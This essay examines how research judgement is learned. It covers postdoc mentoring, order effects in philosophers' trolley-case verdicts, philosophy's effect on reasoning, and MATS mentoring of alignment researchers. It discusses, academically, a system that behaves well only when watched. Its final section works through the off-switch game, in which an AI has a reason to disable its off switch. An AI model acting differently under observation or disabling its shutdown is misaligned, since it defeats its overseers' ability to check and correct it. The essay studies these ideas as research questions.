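The laboratory head's actions made no detectable difference. Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate and a temporary post) took part in laboratory discussions, but merely having postdocs in the laboratory didn't predict improvement. Active senior students also seemed to help in some years. In interviews with 82 of the students, about half described postdocs as valued mentors, most often because the postdocs gave hands-on instruction or feedback. In *Mentoring relationships between doctoral students and postdocs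 in the lab sciences*, Blaney, Kang and colleagues later looked more closely at how 53 students and their postdocs worked together.

Feldon and colleagues overstate their result when they describe students with active postdocs as over four times as likely to improve. Their figure of 4.2 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of chances when the outcome is common. If 25 per cent of students without active postdocs improved steadily, their odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.4 to 1, or a chance of 58 per cent, which is a little over twice as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is also very wide, from 1.6 to 11.1.

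The study has other weaknesses. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors, and although they corrected for this, some of the results could still be flukes. By the fourth year, up to 57 per cent of the skill scores were missing. Laboratories where postdocs join in discussions may also be better funded or friendlier. Heads of laboratories may have taught something even though the study found no effect for them, because students reported only whether someone took part, not how well. And if nearly all heads take part in discussions, the study had hardly any laboratories for comparison.

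Even so, the result makes sense. A postdoc is likely to be in the room when a student is about to choose the wrong control, while the professor may hear about it a month later. Postdocs also learned these skills more recently. A professor may no longer notice steps that a postdoc still has to think about, just as the surgeons left out most of their decisions when they taught an operation.

Students don't automatically adopt the standards of whoever is senior to them, or at least not at once. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* reports two randomised trials in which doctoral students read about a researcher tempted to use a doubtful method. Of those who also read about a postdoc's experience, 43 per cent chose the doubtful method, compared with 45 per cent of the others. In the second trial, 40 per cent of students whose imaginary supervisor didn't object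 to the method chose it, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. That gap could be due to chance, but reading a few sentences about an imaginary supervisor is a poor test of how five years with a real one would affect students.

Feldon's study concerns the skills of carrying out research and writing it up, which a student practises every day. But a student may choose a research question only a few times in a doctorate, and a postdoc who has made that choice twice might be less help than a professor who has watched thirty students make it. In philosophy there is usually no laboratory. If Ruth sees her supervisor once a month and works alone in between, she could spend three weeks on an objection that a more experienced student would have talked her out of over lunch.

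## Does long training in philosophy improve judgement?

A student who learns judgement from a supervisor also learns the flaws in that supervisor's judgement, so it matters whether experienced philosophers judge well. Studying philosophy seems to make people better at handling arguments. But the order in which philosophers read moral cases sways their verdicts about as much as it sways other people's. Philosophers also get little chance to learn from experience which questions were worth asking.

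### When to trust an expert's hunch

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) agreed on when people should trust expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree when they began writing together. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing that people's quick judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters whose quick judgements were impressively good.

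They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what she has learned. This works only if the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback, so that she can learn what the signs mean. She doesn't have to be able to name them. Some intensive care nurses could tell that a newborn baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers who took them back through particular cases found the signs, including some not yet in the medical literature.

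Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and players usually suffer the consequences of a bad move within the hour. Chess masters practise for roughly 10,000 hours and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

Medicine meets the conditions in some tasks but not others. A nurse soon finds out whether a baby was ill, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened next. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it.

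Philosophy also gives clear feedback on some judgements and not on others. An argument that uses a word in two senses fails for the same reason in ethics as in metaphysics, so students can learn to recognise the fault, and Tom's tutor can point it out within a minute. But when a philosopher judges a moral case, for example by deciding that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, nothing that happens later will show whether she was right. Her colleagues may agree with her, but perhaps only because they had the same teachers.

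People need feedback to know whether their judgements are accurate, however confident they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Similarly, Ruth can't tell whether a step in Singer's argument is weak from how strongly she feels that it is.

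### Two trolleys in two orders

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' verdicts on moral cases are at least steady. They used two famous cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, someone can stop it only by shoving a heavy man in front of it, which kills him.

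In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some saw Switch first and others Push. Everyone rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both actions the same rating.

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
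|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

Most people dislike pushing the man whether they read about it first or second. Their view of the switch is less settled, so those who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch as well. The 19-point gap among philosophers suggests that at least about a fifth would have compared the cases differently if they had read them in the other order, though the order may not have affected the rest.

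At the end, the participants said whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Many philosophers believe that it is. This view, called the doctrine of double effect, would explain why the push is worse than the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46 per cent if they had seen Push first. Some of them had also read about a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases differently, 70 per cent accepted the doctrine. When it encouraged them to treat the cases alike, 28 per cent did. Schwitzgebel thinks that in cases like these, philosophers are skilled mainly at finding principles to justify verdicts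 they have already reached for much the same reasons as everyone else.

In a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their judgements just as much. Order also affected philosophers who already knew the trolley cases, who said they had a stable opinion about them, or who claimed expertise on that problem. Among 104 ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the two actions the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift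 was smaller among the other philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance.

Wording mattered even more. Participants read about a disaster that would kill, for example, 800 people, and chose between a safe plan that would save 200 and a risky one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the risky plan when the outcomes were worded as people saved, and 79 per cent when the same outcomes were worded as deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. Some readers may have taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe plan more attractive. But the wording also swayed philosophers who study such cases, and they should know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

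The effect on principles did not appear again. This time 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when they saw Switch first, and 62 per cent when they saw it second. However, the questionnaire now placed the disaster cases between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones. Even so, the evidence that order sways philosophers' verdicts is much more secure than the evidence that it changes their principles.

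### The philosophers' defence

Most early experiments on moral intuitions tested people with no training in philosophy, so Timothy Williamson replied that they showed little about philosophers. He argued that philosophy students learn to apply general concepts carefully to particular examples, much as law students learn to analyse hypothetical cases. Training could improve the way people handle arguments and cases without removing every bias. Williamson also doubts that there is a special faculty of intuition to attack. In *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, he complains that three of his critics use the word "intuition" without explaining what they mean.

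Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, argued that philosophers can't assume their training protects them, because this is a psychological claim that needs evidence. They considered whether training might help by giving philosophers better-organised concepts, a command of well-established theories, or more practice with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to think that any of these would prevent the mistakes other people make. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why practice with cases might not be enough. Psychiatrists and stockbrokers also get plenty of practice, but without good feedback many don't become better judges.

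After the first trolley study, the philosopher Regina Rini raised a different doubt. Experts who know the trolley cases should remember what they think, whatever order the cases come in. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, because he has been answering that question for decades. Rini suggested that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order might never have formed a settled view, which would be harmless as long as they didn't build theories on those answers. The 2015 study counts against her suggestion, because the philosophers who claimed stable opinions were swayed as much as the rest. But Rini pointed out that people may not like to call their professional opinions unstable.

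The setting was also artificial. Philosophers normally spend months on a case and consider other people's objections, and they seldom rate it on a scale after half a minute. Participants in a seminar might notice an inconsistency that a questionnaire brings out, but the discussion could also lead everyone to adopt the first speaker's verdict.

Later experiments have had mixed results. People often judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else doing it. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that this difference was about as large among philosophers as among other people, but ran in the opposite direction. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes a large online study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of the biases,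 but they did slightly better than the laypeople on some.

Philosophers do better when the task is closer to what they practise. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which they were better than psychology undergraduates at using conceptual information. Miguel Egler and Lewis Ross seem right to argue that researchers should test philosophical skills one at a time instead of asking whether philosophers are experts in general. Weinberg and colleagues were right to ask for evidence, and the evidence on moral cases has mostly counted against philosophers. But Williamson's more modest claim could still be true, because someone can be as easily swayed by wording as everyone else and still be better at finding the gap in an argument.

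In the international survey reported in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, philosophers widely agreed that people in their field are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided on whether they are better at judging them.

### Do philosophy students become better reasoners?

Philosophy students do unusually well on reasoning tests, but they may have been good at reasoning before they started. One common test uses puzzles like this: if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Philosophers are good at such puzzles, but students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course also scored far above average when Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez tested them. In their 2024 review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, they found no good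 evidence that philosophy students do better because they study philosophy.

Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, analysed surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. Students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the college admission test, were more likely to choose philosophy, so Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for SAT scores when comparing philosophy majors with other students.

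Philosophy majors still averaged 573 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, while other students averaged 540. On the LSAT, the law school test that the Princeton researchers also used, philosophy majors averaged 157 and other students 155. Prinzing and Vazquez report effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.35. Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both tests. It ranked only 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE, where philosophy majors did no better than other students. This is reassuring, because if they were simply more able or diligent in ways the SAT had missed, they should have done better at mathematics too.

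The 33-point gap would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations, rather than 0.48, if it were measured against the spread of all GRE takers. An effect of 0.48 implies a standard deviation of about 69 points, and scores among all test-takers varied much more than that. The 0.48 figure seems to come from comparing students who started with similar SAT scores.

Students who graduated from 2010 onwards also rated their own habits, such as how often they looked for new information or considered other points of view. After adjusting for the students' first-year ratings, Prinzing and Vazquez found advantages for philosophy majors of 0.24 on one scale and 0.21 on another. These self-ratings are weaker evidence, since a philosophy course may teach people to describe themselves as open-minded.

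Selection could still explain part of the test results. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so two students with the same SAT score could differ in that ability, and philosophy attracts students who are good at it. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge this. Students can also change major. If students who struggle with philosophy switch to history, they count as history majors, and the philosophy average rises without anyone learning anything. Only students who planned further study took these tests, though Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign that an unusually able group of philosophy majors took them.

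Still, this is good evidence that philosophy courses improve verbal and logical reasoning a little, and a study of trainee teachers in Colombia supports the same conclusion. Prinzing and Vazquez didn't compare ways of teaching, so the benefit could come from tutorials, lectures or just reading difficult books. In the LSAT, as in most tests, students are given an argument and must work out what follows from it or what would weaken it, so their scores don't show whether they can think of questions worth asking.

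### Skill or doctrine?

A supervisor may teach her opinions along with her methods, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Suppose Ruth's supervisor thinks gut reactions to imaginary cases prove very little. Ruth may learn to set aside the pond case and test Singer's principle by its consequences. She will call this rigour, but philosophers who trust such reactions would say she has adopted a controversial theory without arguing for it.

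Philosophers' opinions vary with their specialism. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers at leading departments about 30 questions. About 15 per cent accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Edouard Machery found in 2012 that experts' judgements about what names refer to also varied by subfield. Teaching might cause such differences, but religious people are also probably more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. Self-selection would also affect any comparison of students' views with their supervisors'. If Ruth chose her supervisor because she already distrusted imaginary cases, we can't infer from their agreement that he taught her to distrust them. Personality matters too, since one study found that it predicted experts' judgements about free will.

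A better test would be to ask students for their views before they chose a supervisor and again when they finished, to see whether they had moved towards the supervisor's opinions. Even then, a student might have moved because the supervisor had good arguments, so it would help to know whether she could still defend the other side. Ruth could write the best case she can for trusting reactions to the pond, and philosophers who do trust them could mark it without knowing who wrote it. They would probably notice if she had learned only doctrine.

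Philosophers may hold some opinions because of the order in which they learned the cases. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's variant of Switch, the side track loops back towards the five, so the boxcar would still kill them if the one man's body didn't stop it. His death is a means of saving them, as in Push, yet many moral philosophers think that diverting the boxcar is still permissible. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that they might think so because they first met the loop alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed undergraduates a case like Push first and then a looping version, most of those who raised their hands thought it wrong to kill the one man in either. This was only a show of hands in one lecture. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.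 But if Otsuka is right, a supervisor could pass on a verdict just by teaching the cases in the order she learned them.

Scientists who moved away from their mentors' topics tended to do better, but a philosopher can change topics and still keep all her supervisor's assumptions.

### Quick feedback on arguments, slow feedback on questions

Seminars come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning to judge whether an objection exposes a gap in reasoning. Suppose a philosopher attends a weekly seminar for 30 weeks a year and hears ten objections each time. In ten years she will have heard 3,000 objections and seen most of them succeed or fail within minutes. Strictly, she sees only whether an objection persuades the people in the room, but this is a fairly good guide to whether it exposes a gap, because most people can see a gap once someone has shown it to them.

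In the same ten years she might choose ten research questions. It may take years to find out whether any of them mattered, and publication or citations may show only that the topic was fashionable. She will also learn little about the questions she turned down. Judging which questions will matter partly means forecasting where a field is going, and experts have a poor record at long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years comparing experts' long-term political predictions with those of newspaper readers, and the experts did no better.

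Ruth can still test parts of the choice quickly. Within a week, she could find out whether she can state her question clearly, whether someone has already answered it, and whether people who disagree about famine relief would change their minds if she answered it. An experienced supervisor may be very good at predicting the results of these checks, but her sense of what will seem important in 20 years is much harder to trust.

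The supervisor may not notice the difference herself. Kahneman thinks that professionals become overconfident when they get plenty of feedback on one task and very little on another that draws on the same knowledge. Financial analysts, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will do well without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. A philosopher who has spent 30 years winning arguments may likewise feel just as sure when she tells a student that a question is dull. The student has good reason to respect her and may not see that judging questions is a different task from winning arguments.

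People sometimes learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of being able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, if a supervisor tells every student that a question leads nowhere, none of them will work on it. Twenty years later nobody will have published anything interesting about it, and she will think she was right.

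## How are conceptual alignment researchers mentored now?

Newcomers to conceptual alignment research mostly learn from a mentor they meet for an hour or two a week, in a fellowship that lasts about three months. The largest such programme is MATS, a nonprofit that started in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. By August 2026, MATS had supported more than 630 researchers. Most of its fellows run experiments on AI models, and only a small part of the programme is for theory.

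### MATS and its mentors

MATS now runs three fellowships a year. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort so far. The autumn cohort finished on 4 December after ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and the next will run for twelve weeks from 19 January 2027. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week and get a stipend, housing and meals. About three-quarters then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to work much more independently.

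About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, roughly 18 for every offer. MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. Applicants for the winter 2027 cohort wrote two long answers and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to do experiments then took standardised tests of research taste and technical skill. Theory applicants skipped these and applied directly to streams, which are small groups led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS therefore leaves mentors to judge theory applicants' research taste.

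The time mentors give varies from 30 minutes to several hours a week. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows can expect at least an hour a week, but two biosecurity streams offer one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. Mentors at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, often give two or three hours. One theory mentor spends about two days a week in the same building as the fellows and is free to talk for most of that time. Most mentors also answer messages between meetings.

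Fellows also get help from research managers, who meet most of them weekly to discuss plans, deadlines and whatever is holding the project up. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, the programme wanted support staff as well as mentors for two reasons. Mentors had only an hour or two a week, which technical questions could easily fill. Mentors also helped decide who could stay for the extension, which gave fellows a reason to hide their problems from them. In 2023 the support staff therefore did not share what fellows told them with anyone who evaluated fellows. A fellow who has wasted three weeks on a definition may find this easier to admit to a manager than to a mentor, though the manager may not be able to tell whether the definition is worth saving.

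### A week in a theory stream

Suppose Ruth, who has studied mathematics and philosophy, joins a stream with the same timetable as Abram Demski's summer 2026 stream. Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, and his stream studied when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. By that formula, someone who scores 5 out of 10 in both skills (5 × 5 = 25) fits much better than someone who scores 9 in one and 1 in the other (9 × 1 = 9).

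Ruth and her mentor settled on a topic in the second week, and it is now the fourth. She is trying to define when one learning system should trust another. In her draft, she proposes that system A should trust system B if B's past predictions have been more accurate than A's. She spends Monday and Tuesday trying to prove that A will do better in the long run if it follows this rule.

On Wednesday Ruth meets alone with her mentor for an hour. He asks what happens if B can tell when A is checking its predictions. Ruth sees that B could be accurate whenever A checks and still mislead A on the one occasion that matters. Her proof may still hold if she assumes that B behaves the same whether or not A is checking, but that is most of what she meant by trust. They spend the rest of the hour discussing whether to state the assumption openly or start again with a different definition.

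On Thursday another fellow presents at a two-hour group meeting, and Ruth raises objections. She also sees her research manager, who asks which of the two options she will put in the research plan due halfway through the programme. In the remaining time she works alone, talks to other fellows and perhaps goes to a seminar. She spends three of her 40 hours with her mentor, only one of them alone with him. Over twelve weeks she will have about twelve hours of individual supervision.

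Her week includes coaching, articulation and seminar critique. She will see modelling only if her mentor works on something unsolved in front of the group, and the timetable doesn't require this. She has more say over her question than Tom had over his essay titles, but she chooses it only once in twelve weeks. Fellows in other streams may not choose at all. In a 2023 survey, about a quarter of respondents had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. The rest were somewhere in between.

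### The small conceptual part

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 streams under its Empirical track and six under Theory for winter 2027, with four of the six listed under both. Streams vary in size, so these numbers don't show what share of fellows work on theory, but theory is clearly a small part of the programme.

Even within theory, many projects depend more on mathematics than on philosophical argument. The Alignment Research Center wants strong mathematicians to help explain mechanically how neural networks behave, and another stream uses tools from statistical physics. Streams on AI welfare and on how groups of agents interact are closer to what philosophers would call conceptual work. Across the track, MATS looks for people willing to "sit with problems where the right formalization is itself part of the work". It expects a paper, a conceptual write-up or some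 other finished product by the end, but accepts that theory takes longer and that many fellows will still be refining their results afterwards.

A few other programmes are more conceptual. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has run summer fellowships since 2022 for researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Each fellow works with a mentor from AI safety for about three months. Someone who has spent years studying animal behaviour already has good judgement about that field, and part of the mentor's job is to show them which alignment questions that judgement might help with. MATS recommends PIBBSS to its applicants as a way to get research experience. Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, has run a fellowship in agent foundations.

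Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022, was the most direct attempt to train people to find their own questions. It paid a handful of people for three months to develop new conceptual approaches to alignment rather than join a mentor's existing project. In cognitive apprenticeship terms, it went almost straight to exploration, so participants risked spending all three months on an idea that avoided the main problem. Refine ran only once, with too few people to show whether the approach works.

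### What the programmes try to teach

MATS has described its aims as depth, breadth and taste. Rocket and colleagues define depth as a thorough understanding of one specialism and the technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and research agendas, and a large stock of useful theorems and ideas. Taste means research taste, including knowing when to give up. Ruth needed depth to attempt her proof. With breadth, she would have known that other people had already worried about systems that behave well only when watched, and taste might have led her to ask about that before spending two days on the proof.

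In interviews about the 2022 cohorts, seven current and former MATS mentors described what had made their best fellows stand out. They mentioned endurance, resourcefulness, readiness to ask for help and a concrete understanding of how AI could go wrong. Some also thought that newcomers read too little. The interviewer listened for remarks about better judgement or research taste but rarely heard any. Mentors may have felt awkward saying that their best fellows were simply better thinkers, or they may have seen little of their fellows' taste because the mentors had often chosen the projects.

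Those qualities would help in almost any job, and a fellow can probably improve some of them in twelve weeks. Conceptual skill seems to take longer. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report by MATS staff, describes "Connectors", strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment, as hard to develop because they need extensive study, debate and immersion in the field over a long time. "Iterators", who carry out experiments quickly within an established approach, are easier to train on the job. If this is right, Ruth's twelve weeks are only a start. The extension gives her longer, and so might a new MATS residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers pursuing ambitious agendas. Neither guarantees her more of her mentor's time.

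John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher who mentored several early MATS cohorts, tried to put more of his skill into words. In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), he argued that much of an expert's hidden skill is keeping track of something nobody else can see. A mathematician following a proof, for example, may be testing each line on a concrete example. A learner watching her write will miss this, but can find out by asking what she is tracking. This is a quick version of the interviews researchers used to find out what surgeons leave out of their lessons, and it works only if the expert notices what she is tracking.

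Wentworth also wrote down principles he used to judge other people's project ideas, such as tackling the central difficulties of alignment instead of avoiding them. He thought the list captured most but not all of his judgement. Ruth could apply the principle about central difficulties to her definition only if she first saw that a system that behaves differently when watched is one of those difficulties rather than an awkward exception.

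Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside neural networks, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and given some of the most detailed advice on learning research taste. In *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste* (2025), he points out that feedback on the choice of a project is slow, as it is for philosophers choosing questions, but that feedback on smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next, comes much sooner. To learn more from a mentor, he suggests guessing what they will say, then asking for their reasons if the guess was wrong.

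Ruth could do this every week. Before Wednesday's meeting, she might write down the objection she expects from her mentor. If she guesses "the proof has a gap" and he asks about B's behaviour when unwatched, she learns she was looking in the wrong place. After twelve weeks she would have compared a dozen or more guesses with his actual objections, instead of getting one verdict on a project. But she would be learning to predict her mentor, which makes her a better researcher only to the extent that he is right.

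### Do experienced researchers have the same taste?

Researchers may not agree enough for anyone to learn a common standard from them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience score 135 AI-written research proposals. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others who had scored the same pair 53 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent.

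The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements they were now strongly confident about, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68 per cent. When the gap between the two scores was also at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement was about 80 per cent. But across all the revised judgements, agreement was only 49 per cent, so discussion didn't bring the researchers closer to a shared view in general. It may have helped them recognise which of their opinions others would share.

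The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart because they all came from the same model and were all for experiments. Senior mentors might also agree with each other more. But conceptual proposals could produce even less agreement, since people can at least test an experimental proposal by running the experiment. Even if Ruth learns to predict one mentor perfectly, another good researcher might still disagree with many of her choices.

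### Select for taste, teach it, or leave it to the job?

Nanda thinks people can learn taste, but he also looks for it in applicants. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he lists "good taste" among the qualities he values and explains it as choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. His selection process lets him see applicants at work. Ha (2025), announcing the summer 2026 places for MATS, described a five-week online trial for about 32 people, of whom about eight would go on to the full twelve weeks. He can learn much more about applicants from five weeks of research than from a form, and those who aren't chosen still get some practice.

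Other mentors care mainly about how well fellows can carry out research, and reportedly think that taste and strategy can come later, on the job. This is reasonable for a laboratory where senior people set the direction, because a newcomer can run someone else's experiments for two years and gradually see why some were worth running. A conceptual researcher can do less before developing taste, because deciding which definition to try is a large part of the work.

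Employers' preferences also affect how researchers are mentored. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a 2026 discussion of jobs in AI safety, describes a strong preference for people who can run experiments quickly. But it also reports that organisations expect taste and strategic judgement to matter more within two to five years, as AI takes over junior technical work. Programmes that select for today's jobs may therefore be choosing people for the tasks AI is most likely to take over.

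One critic thinks that MATS selects for the wrong things. Replying to an online claim that *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the critic said that the typical participant had been getting weaker. According to the critic, half of those finishing the programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival, though they might be better at machine learning. Both sides could be right, because they may be judging different skills. The criticism would be serious for conceptual researchers, since someone who can't explain the problem is unlikely to pick a good question about it. But it is one person's impression, and nobody has published test results that would confirm it.

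Selecting for taste is only useful if programmes can detect it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, covers 393 people who took a test in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. Mentors shortlisted 47 per cent of those whose results exceeded expectations and 12 per cent of those whose results fell below them. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant would have a higher taste score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 63 per cent of the time. Scores had almost no correlation with the main measure of research and technical skill (0.03), so the test measured something different. But the analysis shows only that the test predicted which applicants mentors wanted, not that it predicted who would later choose good questions, and mentors may have seen the results before they decided.

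A companion analysis from May 2026, *MATS fellow selection*, suggests that applications are a weak guide to how fellows will do. In three cohorts, information in the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The test may still be useful, because applicants who would have scored badly had probably been rejected already. Mentors scored several qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one general impression. The ratings might therefore make it hard to identify a fellow with excellent technique but poor taste.

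### What happens to the alumni

By MATS's latest count, 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and the programme has produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. These are good results, but many of the alumni would probably have found such jobs anyway, because MATS accepts only about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and prefers people who have already done research and are committed to the field. The figures also don't separate theorists from everyone else.

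The results of earlier surveys can depend heavily on who replies. In 2024, 78 per cent of the 72 alumni who answered a MATS survey were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently, but only 46 per cent of alumni had replied. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of the others were working on alignment, and 90 per cent if all of them were. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and even an exact figure would include the effect of selection.

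When MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skill and 30 said it had strengthened their CV, while 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A programme could therefore help careers a lot without improving reasoning much. The results also reflect only the opinions of people who were admitted and chose to reply.

Fellows' publication records depend on two rounds of selection. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, from the same set of analyses, gives figures for three cohorts. In total, 115 of the 154 fellows who stayed for the extension (75 per cent) have published at least once since, compared with 55 of the 90 who left after the main programme (61 per cent). Those who stayed had more time and support, but they had also needed their mentor's endorsement, so either the extension or the selection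 could explain their higher rate. Someone who publishes a lot may also still be choosing poor questions.

Fellows in a recent cohort rated the programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, according to MATS. But Deslauriers and colleagues found at Harvard that ratings like these are a poor guide to learning. Mentors' ratings of their fellows have stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. These ratings are also weak evidence about the teaching, because mentors had picked the fellows they were rating.

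The closest thing to a measure of research taste is a survey from the winter of 2023–24, in which fellows estimated how much they had improved. MATS reported average gains of 1.93 points out of 10 for breadth, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.35 for research taste. This order is plausible because people can broaden their knowledge in a few weeks more easily than they can improve their judgement. But the fellows rated themselves, and there was no comparison group. Some might even rate their own taste lower after learning what good taste looks like.

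No programme seems to have published a comparison of the people it accepted with those who narrowly missed out. MATS has the records to try one. It put about 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026, and about 24 people will have done Nanda's five-week trial without getting one of the eight places. Mentors ranked these people below the fellows, so the groups won't match exactly, but they are far more alike than the fellows and the other 2,000 applicants.

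## What does the evidence suggest for training conceptual alignment researchers?

Nobody has tested one way of training conceptual alignment researchers against another, so any advice is an inference from other fields. Research on philosophers, scientists and surgeons suggests that mentors should let fellows watch them work on problems the mentors haven't yet solved, and that people who recently finished training can do much of the daily coaching. This research is less useful for deciding how to teach fellows to choose questions.

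The evidence can be applied most safely where conceptual alignment research resembles the work that was studied. Conceptual alignment researchers, like philosophers, make long arguments that can fail at a single step, and their standards for a good argument or definition are mostly unwritten. A method that helps students find the weak step in Singer's argument will probably help them find one in an argument about AI.

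But alignment theorists, unlike laser builders, have few results that they all count as successes, so mentors can't point to many examples of what they want fellows to produce. It may take years to learn whether a definition of trust was worth having. Mentors also disagree about the basics, such as whether future AI systems will pursue goals the way much of the mathematics assumes.

### Would an unsure AI let people switch it off?

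Suppose Ruth's mentor spends a group meeting on whether an AI that isn't sure what people want would let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a well-known answer, but he has forgotten most of it and works the problem out aloud.

The mentor begins with an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. He then considers an AI that is unsure how much its action is worth. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel, which might be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average, so it beats doing nothing, which is worth 0. The mentor guesses that Rob's uncertainty will make it leave the switch alone, and he tests the guess on a switch that turns Rob off at random half the time. Leaving that switch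 alone is worth only 5 on average, so Rob would do better to disable it. He concludes that uncertainty isn't enough and that the switch must also give Rob information.

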